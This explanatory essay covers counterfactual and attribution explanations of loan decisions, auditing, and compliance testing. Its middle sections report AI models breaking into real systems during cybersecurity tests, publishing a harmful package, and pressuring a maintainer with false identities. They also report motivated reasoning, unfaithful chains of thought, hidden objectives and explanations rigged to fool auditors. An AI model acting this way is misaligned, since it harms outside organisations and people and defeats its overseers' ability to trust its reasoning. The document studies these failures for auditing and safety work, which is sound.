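A counterfactual is useful for recourse because it shows people what to aim for. It is less useful for contesting a decision because it is based on the bank's formula and doesn't test whether that formula is sound.

Wachter and colleagues reply that counterfactuals can guide people to errors in their data. That works if the counterfactual names the incorrect feature. With deviations of 10 and 2, the bank tells the applicant whose file lists a debt of 15 instead of 12 that they needed an income of 44, so they check their income and find nothing wrong. With deviations of 10 and 10, the bank would have named the debt, and they would probably have found the mistake.

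Giving several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, would solve the problem here because the formula has only two inputs. It is harder with realistic data. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Nobody would read them all, so someone has to choose which ones to present.

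### Changes that a person cannot make

Some counterfactuals are no use even for recourse, because they name something the person can't change. Lists of important features have a similar weakness. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) says that American lenders often choose the reasons in a refusal letter by taking the features with the highest attribution scores. It calls these "reasons without recourse" when altering those features would not change the decision.

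In one of their examples, a model approves people under 60 if they have savings of at least 60,000, and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. A 65-year-old with small savings is refused, and the baseline for comparison is a younger, approved person with large savings. Either difference alone would cause a refusal, so the Shapley value attributes half of the decision to age and half to savings. A letter that named savings as a reason would be accurate, but this person could save 60,000 and be refused again because of their age.

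Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, the proportion of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In another invented example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would always lead to approval, and age scores 0.

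In another example, a model trained on real lending data had refused a person. The four features with the highest SHAP scores were all either impossible to change or unable to alter the result. The responsiveness scores identified the only two features that could alter it, monthly income and having multiple credit lines. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is. The responsiveness score also ignores effort, so repaying a small debt counts the same as repaying a huge one. But if every feature scores 0, the lender at least knows not to send a letter implying that one change would be enough.

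### Advice that expires

The smallest possible change is fragile because it leaves people right on the pass mark. An applicant may need a year to raise their income from 40 to 44, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. If the weight on debt rises from 0.8 to 0.81, the applicant scores 22 − 12.15 = 9.85 and the bank refuses them again, although they made the change it asked for.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (*Robust to Which Model Change?*, 2026) measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for people with unfavourable predictions. They made 200 changed versions of each network, for example by retraining it from a different random start, resampling its training data, or slightly altering its parameters. The table shows how often counterfactuals for one dataset, HELOC (home-equity credit records), still worked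 on the changed networks.

| Method | Still valid | Average size of the requested change |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 |

Nearly half of the advice from the original method was no longer valid after the networks changed, even though the changes were modest. Even resampling the training data, which had the largest effect on predictions, altered only about 5% of them on average across the four datasets.

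RobX's advice was the most durable but required changes about three times as large. APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off on the credit data. But on breast cancer data, only 11% of its counterfactuals remained valid after retraining from a different random start. A lender would therefore need to test a method on its own data and with the kinds of model updates it expects to make. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not consider how long people need to make the changes.

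Other researchers look for advice that holds for many models at once. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for changes that would work across the models that fit the data almost equally well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes related work on recourse that still succeeds if people follow it imperfectly. A bank could also suggest only small changes and promise to approve anyone who makes them within a year. The bank would then risk approving people whom its new model would refuse for good reason.

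Language models have trouble giving good advice about how to change their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The edits usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically made one too small to change the prediction. Similarly, a bank might tell a loan applicant to reach a much higher income than the loan required, and then, when asked for the minimum, give a figure too low to qualify.

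### When explanation methods disagree

Feature attributions also depend on technical choices, including which method to use. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method, but weighed against refusal according to another.

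Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets and found that agreement varied widely. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the image regions in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the individual pixels in unrelated orders (a correlation of 0.001). For sentences from news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to less than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

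In a separate survey, 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work described how they dealt with them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the method with better documentation, and five had no solution. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

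*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. An engineer should therefore check that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before drawing conclusions from a disagreement. A refused applicant usually can't make this comparison because they receive only one explanation.

Credit models still show the problem in 2026. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank the features of a credit-risk model by overall importance. The two methods agreed on eight of the top ten, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh with SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the method, SHAP, the same but grouped a numerical feature, age, into bands. This materially changed the attributions in a large majority of cases,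 though it changed the predicted class in at most 5.8%. The order of the features barely changed, so a letter listing the main reasons would often have stayed the same.

One response is to treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence that they are right. In a credit case study, *XALIGN* (2026) puts more confidence in the effects of loan duration and amount, on which several methods agree, than in the effect of age, on which they partly disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that the methods agree. This makes the explanations more consistent, but their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right, because the model was trained to produce it.

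### Explanations that suit the provider

An engineer debugging a model wants the most accurate explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to object to.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bank could cherry-pick a counterfactual explanation without saying anything false. In one example, a model refuses a 30-year-old woman with an income of 25,000 and a temporary job. It would have approved a man with an income of 28,000 who was otherwise the same. It would also have approved a 31-year-old woman with an income of 26,000 and a permanent job.

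If the bank's policy is to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it has to report the first, which changes two features while the second changes three. But the bank can look at both and then announce that it prefers the smallest overall distance. On a standard scale, the second counterfactual is slightly closer, at 1.025 compared with 1.044, so the bank can report it instead and the woman never learns that her gender mattered.

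Hinns and colleagues found that ordinary differences in settings often affect the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking does, so even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell a self-serving choice from an innocent one.

A dishonest developer can also build the model itself to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) made models that decided almost entirely by race or gender but whose explanations usually ranked a harmless factor as most important. This is possible because LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a person's data, and a model can behave differently on those than on real people. The deception worked more reliably against LIME than against SHAP. Anyone who compared the model's decisions about real people of different races could still detect the discrimination.

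Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations produced after the fact can't do what the law wants from them when the two sides have opposing interests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank expects that a refused applicant might use the explanation against it.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank has to choose an explanation method, its settings and the data for comparison. It also chooses the model.
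3. Each choice can change the explanation, and outsiders can't show that a reasonable choice is wrong.
4. The bank can therefore pick an explanation that protects it.
5. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the model's decisions directly, and would no longer need the explanation.

Their experiments support the second and third steps. They used one model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data, then tried them on another model of similar accuracy that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half changed the second model's decision. A bank can therefore change its explanations by switching models, and can justify the switch on other grounds.

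The third step still goes too far. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of 44 would have been enough, a court with access to the bank's model can check that claim. Outsiders can expose a false explanation, but they can't easily challenge the decision to report one true explanation instead of another. The fifth step is convincing for an examiner but not for the applicant, who can't run the model and still needs to know which record to check.

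### Fixed methods, outside testers and simpler models

Hinns and colleagues recommend preventing cherry-picking through standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect it afterwards. A regulator could require banks to fix the distance, the population used for the deviations and a rule for breaking ties before they make any decisions. The bank in the loan example could then no longer choose whether to mention income or debt after seeing a file, though it could still influence the explanation through its choice of model. A dishonest developer who knows the method in advance can also try to build a model that fools it. In the experiments by Slack and colleagues, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so examiners have good reason to add tests that the developer can't predict.

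Bordt and colleagues would rather have independent examiners test the decisions directly. An examiner could submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender, or compare refusal rates on data the bank did not select. This avoids relying on an explanation the bank chose, but it requires skilled staff and access to the model. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still need to work out which legal requirements an examiner could check this way.

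They also expect simple, readable models to be harder to misrepresent, though they knew of no research that had tested this. Simplicity may not be enough. The loan formula has only two inputs and two weights, yet the bank can still choose whether to tell the applicant about income or debt. If the bank published the formula and the pass mark, applicants could work out every counterfactual, but the bank would lose the secrecy that counterfactual explanations let it keep.

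## Auditing a system after something irregular happens

This kind of audit starts from an irregularity, such as an impossible score or an unexpected transfer of data, and looks for its cause. It ends in a reported finding, whether or not anyone then changes the model. An organisation that audits its own system can choose which true explanation to report, just as a bank can when it explains its own refusals. Some readers will suspect the organisation of protecting itself, so the report has to give them enough evidence to check the finding.

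The work has five steps:

1. Preserve the records. The auditor copies the input, the output, the logs and the exact version of the model before anyone corrects or retrains anything.
2. Replay the event. The loan formula should give the same score every time. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the auditor has to replay the event many times and count how often it recurs.
3. List rival causes, including those that would embarrass whoever ordered the audit.
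4. Change one factor at a time and see whether the irregularity disappears.
5. Corroborate the result with a method that would go wrong for different reasons.

Explanations help mainly by suggesting possible causes of the irregularity. The auditor still needs replays and outside evidence to find out which one is right.

### A loan score of −100

Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a score of −100, far below any it has given before. The file lists an income of 40 and a debt of 150. Replaying the calculation gives 20 − 120 = −100, so the program followed its formula.

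The score is 117 points below the average applicant's 17. Debt contributes −112 and income −5, so the auditor should look at the debt field. The choice of baseline changed the explanation of the original refusal, but it hardly matters here because debt also accounts for the entire difference of −110 from the barely approved applicant.

The attribution can't show that the figure is wrong, since some people do owe 150. The auditor asks the applicant's lender for a statement, which gives the debt as 15. Correcting only that number gives a score of 8, which is still a refusal. The recording error caused the anomaly but not the refusal, so a report that blamed the refusal on a typing mistake would be false. For someone whose debt of 12 was recorded as 120, the same mistake would have caused both the anomaly and the refusal, because correcting it would raise the score from −76 to 10.4.

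Preserving the records matters because a clerk might correct the debt before the auditor arrives. The auditor would then find a score of −100 next to a debt of 15, which looks like a fault in the formula, because a debt weight of 8 instead of 0.8 would produce that score. The auditor could rule out a wrong weight by running the average applicant through the program, since the right weight gives 17 and the wrong one gives −55, but the evidence of what happened would still be lost.

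To find out how 150 got into the file, the auditor needs a log of where the value came from, because no explanation of the model shows this. The log might show that scanning software had read "15.0" as "150". The auditor then has to find other files with the same fault, most of which won't look strange. For example, an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 1 should score 14.2. If the file gives the debt as 10, they score 7, and the bank refuses them without anyone noticing the error.

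### Four incidents during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

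Anthropic's July account described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly written in their chains of thought that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed this. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a deeper analysis. That analysis, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on 9 September and withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about what the models believed from their statements alone.

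The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. The original search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe as these four.

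| Model | What happened | How the model's reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package and entered a company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took and altered data from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Real, but included in the exercise |
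| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an unrelated system after failing to quit the task | Part of the exercise |

### Why the July explanation failed

Anthropic mainly examined what the models did and what they wrote in their chains of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When it met signs of a real system, it usually took them as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

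The researchers tested whether the model could have read this evidence correctly by showing each result it had received to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled a result as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the results as simulated in 72% of cases and did not address whether they were real in the rest.

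Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model had read in its prompt that it was in a simulation and the copies had no such information. It would also help to know how often the copies call a simulated result real. But a model that weighed the evidence fairly would have become less confident in the prompt as contrary results accumulated, and Mythos 5 became more confident in it.

The researchers saw this by pausing the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. When it published the package, about 1,300 actions later, the rate was close to zero. Acknowledgements also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see.

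Some answers contradicted each other. When the model admitted a chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing anyway, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. At least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. Anthropic warns that the wording of a question changes the answer, so follow-up questions are more useful for detecting an unreliable account than for finding the correct one.

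### Editing the evidence and replaying the event

The strongest evidence against the July account came from resampling, in which researchers edit a transcript, restart the model from the edit and count how often it takes each action. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, signs that they were real should have made it attack less.

Adding signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

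The stated belief did matter, though. When the researchers added a line saying that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The July account was therefore not completely wrong, but it was too simple, because doubt about whether the system was simulated had not been enough to stop the model.

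Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects the model continued partly because it was already under way, a factor absent from its stated reasons.

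For Opus 4.7, changing one factor at a time separated two explanations that are easy to confuse. The model had recognised that the company was real, so its mistake could not have been about simulation. Anthropic tested whether it depended on permission:

| What the researchers added to the transcript | Replays in which the model accessed the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
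| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all only reading |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Signs that access was forbidden made a difference, but more proof that the company was real did not. When asked directly, the model answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When then asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that it had none.

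Replays also changed the assessment of the internal research model, whose behaviour had looked the most reassuring. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it stopped its attack when it recognised a company's name. But when researchers restarted it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so someone who read only the transcript would have taken a rare event for the model's normal behaviour. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. If the same tendency governed every decision, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

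This model's stated belief did seem to affect its behavior. It stopped in every replay where the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated. When it had an explicit way to quit the task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline.

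Resampling has its own weaknesses. The edited evidence may look artificial, another model has to make up the outside systems' responses, and a replay that starts halfway includes everything the model did before that point. Automated graders also classified most of the results. A constant grader bias affects comparisons between two conditions less than it affects a single percentage, so the comparisons deserve more weight than the individual rates.

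### What the activations added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which describe the models' activations in words. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, even though nothing in the surrounding text did.

A second tool measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The difference is small but consistent with the first tool's result.

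The descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions are harder to interpret. Of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions could mean that the model internally represented its actions as harmful, or they could be accurate summaries of the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

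Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. They are weak additional evidence that Mythos 5's stated confidence didn't reflect everything it had registered. They don't establish that it knew it was attacking real systems, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was deliberately misleading anyone in its reasoning.

### The search for a root cause

The September report attributes the incidents to two tendencies: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. These terms classify the behaviour but don't explain where it came from, so Anthropic also examined the training.

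One possibility was that training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, which should then have become more common as training went on. For Mythos 5, an automated classifier flagged 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. This counts against the idea, but the flagged cases were mild, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, and Anthropic is unsure how closely they relate to the incident.

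The researchers also found that in about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by noting that a website was simulated. This was true in training, but a model trained mostly on simulated websites may come to assume that any unfamiliar website is simulated too.

The best experimental evidence comes from exercises that Anthropic left out of the training of the released Mythos 5. Each exercise presents a task that is impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting this. Anthropic had trained one version of the model with early forms of these exercises and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. The researchers later took a copy from partway through training, which averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and trained it with a wider set of the exercises. Its score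 fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the exercises, because the released version's reward had also been changed to discourage unnecessary questions. The exercises also can't explain everything, since older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same test but didn't cause the most severe incident.

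These methods did not reveal a single root cause for the incidents. The four models came from different training runs and went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, while the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times but could not because of a fault in the test software. All four had the open connection, however, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That makes the configuration mistake a cause of all four, but it doesn't explain why the models used the connection as they did.

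### The UK AI Security Institute's inquiry

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in the same month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Within about an hour they had stopped the tests and isolated the machines. They reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the 17 occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

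In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The internet access was deliberate, unlike in Anthropic's incidents. AISI listed several factors that could have contributed, including a mistake in some prompts that made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI found that this mistake was not enough to explain the behaviour, because the model had acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. The August report was more careful than Anthropic had been in July about what the model had understood. AISI said it could not yet be certain when the model knew it was acting on the real world.

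AISI had investigated this question separately by October, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarises that inquiry. Long tasks exceed what a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. In the incident, these summaries had called real people "personas", so the model was reading its own mistake back as an established fact. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

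With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

In Anthropic's replays, an explicit statement had stopped the original plan every time. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic put its statement in the latest response the model had read, while AISI put its instruction in a summary, after which the model could take up to 50 more turns. Anthropic's experiment with reminders showed that their effect fades quickly.

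Answers and actions also diverged in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would also have one. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning.

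The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it appears. The maintainer was real, so a model could defend that conclusion with good arguments and needed bad ones only to argue that the maintainer was simulated. A fairer test would include cases where the target really is simulated and check whether the errors then favour caution. This problem doesn't weaken the evidence from the gap between answers and actions.

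To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or less. Newer Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also recognised much more often that they were in a test of their behaviour, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main replays of the incident. Replays are less useful for investigating an incident if the model can tell that it is in one.

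The AISI and Anthropic inquiries reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5, but they were not fully independent. The organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and each had an interest in the result, Anthropic because it had built the model and AISI because it had set up the exercise. The September revision is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest, since a misaligned model is more damaging to a developer than a configuration mistake. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

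METR is to provide an outside view of both. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. Neither Anthropic's report nor AISI's includes METR's findings. In August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already published a brief investigation of a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

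### How far to trust a chain of thought

Researchers had reason to doubt models' explanations of their own answers long before these incidents. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

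Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Later models were trained to reason at length, which could have made their written reasoning more faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

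A model can use a hint like that without writing anything down, but carrying out a complicated plan without written reasoning is harder. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models struggled to hide their intentions when the task required them to reason in writing.

The 2026 incidents fit this division. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the chains of thought record in detail what the models planned, tried and abandoned. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood their incident without the chains of thought. But these texts were a poor guide to why a model judged an action acceptable. Mythos 5 stated in one sentence that the environment was simulated, and the resampling showed that making this statement less likely barely changed what the model did.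 Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into accepting that the environment was simulated.

Sometimes the reasoning leaves out what an auditor is looking for. In AISI's replays, models that continued the attack considered possible harm to real people in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. An auditor can't infer from this omission that a model was unaware of the harm, because the same models often described it correctly when asked.

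Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair reason to start with them, but both rely on the model's own account, so they can't corroborate each other very well. Anthropic abandoned its July explanation after comparing the model's account with what it did when the evidence changed.

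### Audits with a known answer

Nobody can check the auditors' conclusions about the 2026 incidents against a known cause. Researchers therefore also hold exercises in which one group plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write whatever it predicted would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. This hidden objective included exploiting the reward models' mistakes.

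Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The successful teams had access to the model's parameters and training data. Their methods included searching the data, questioning the model and studying its activations with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only send the model prompts. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but the result suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model is at a serious disadvantage.

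Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned this exercise into a benchmark for AI agents that audit models. Agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder were better at finding the root cause of the model's misalignment than agents with the comparison tools. They could succeed even when neither they nor the autoencoder had seen the training data that caused the misalignment. Outside auditors rarely have access to that data.

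The result is compatible with the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, where the same kind of tool didn't help agents predict the effect of an edit. A planted objective influences a model's behaviour in many conversations, so an agent has many chances to come across a description of it. Showing that one detail caused one action is a different problem, and in Anthropic's inquiry edited replays gave the clearest answers.

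Success at finding planted faults also doesn't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Participants in such an exercise know that there is something to find, whereas an auditor investigating a real irregularity may be dealing with a typing error. Including some models with nothing planted in them would show how many hidden objectives auditors report when there are none.

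## Testing and monitoring compliance with safety standards

Compliance work starts from a requirement that always applies, such as a limit on how many approved borrowers may default. It continues even while everything looks normal, unlike an audit, which begins when something looks wrong. Whether compliance work requires explanations depends mostly on the kind of standard.

### Outcomes, process and reasons

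The bank could set three kinds of standard for its loan model:

| What the standard covers | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | No more than 4% of approved applicants default | Count the defaults |
| Process | Someone who did not build the model reviews it before use | Inspect the records |
| Reasons | The model does not use the applicant's religion | Find out what affects the score |

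Only the standard on reasons is about why the model gives its outputs, so only that standard inherently needs an explanation. A process standard may require the developers to write one, but an inspector can confirm that the document exists without learning whether the explanation is faithful.

A simple test is sometimes enough to check compliance even with a standard that restricts the reasons for a decision. American lending law, for example, forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race or religion. If religion is one of a lending model's inputs, a tester can change it in a few thousand applicants' files, keep everything else the same and see whether any score changes.

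Compliance is harder to test when a model isn't given an applicant's religion but could infer it from the purchase records it is given, because there is no religion field to change. An attribution might show that spending at a particular bookshop lowers the score. Someone still has to decide whether that counts as using religion, because the answer depends on what the standard means, which no explanation method can determine.

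### Failures too rare to count

Counting failures works well when they are common and each one does little harm. A bank can let 4% of its loans default and adjust the pass mark. For large passenger aircraft, regulators require that system failures that would probably kill everyone on board happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier for test runs (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials), showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish this level of reliability for software.

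If failures are rare and minor, the developer can release the system and count them in use. But if a single failure could bring down an aircraft or put harmful code into software that thousands of companies run, the developer can't wait for one to happen. They need evidence before release about how people built the system and how it reaches its outputs.

Explanations can supply some of that evidence, but they are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. The rule that gave asthma patients a low risk of dying from pneumonia was enough to keep hospitals from using the neural networks. If the rules had looked sensible, the hospitals would still not have known how often the networks would send the wrong patient home. Nobody knows how to use a heatmap that reveals no problems to show that a model's failure rate is as low as one in a billion.

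### Bank models under the 2026 guidance

An approval test evaluates one version of a model on one set of data at one time. It can take weeks and cover the whole model. Continuous monitoring has to use few enough resources to be repeated every month, or for every output. It also needs limits that people agreed on beforehand and someone who will act when the model exceeds them.

American banks do both. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three banking agencies issued together on 17 April to replace a well-known letter from 2011, SR 11-7. It divides validation into three parts:

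- Conceptual soundness covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For the loan formula, a reviewer would ask where the 0.8 came from.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as how many people with each score repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

Explanations appear in only one of the three parts, the one on conceptual soundness. According to the guidance, evaluating a model's theoretical construction suits some models, but "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for the rest.

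The guidance puts more weight on who checks the model. It asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An attribution that shows a serious fault is of little use if the only person who reads it can't delay the release. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

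Purchased models are harder to validate because the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand the design of such models and to monitor their results. A validator who can only submit inputs and read the scores can at least change one input at a time and see how the score changes.

The guidance is not binding, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic, so the loan formula might not count as a model. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses a language model to handle applications has to work out its own controls.

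### Machine learning in aircraft

Because some failures are too rare to count, aviation regulators have long regulated the development process. Developers of conventional flight software trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test that code, with more checks when a failure could do more harm. They can't trace requirements this way in a neural network, because no line of code or single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain".

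The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out a replacement called learning assurance in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, and verifies the trained model on data not used in training. Learning assurance is still largely a process standard, but it covers the data and the training as well as the code.

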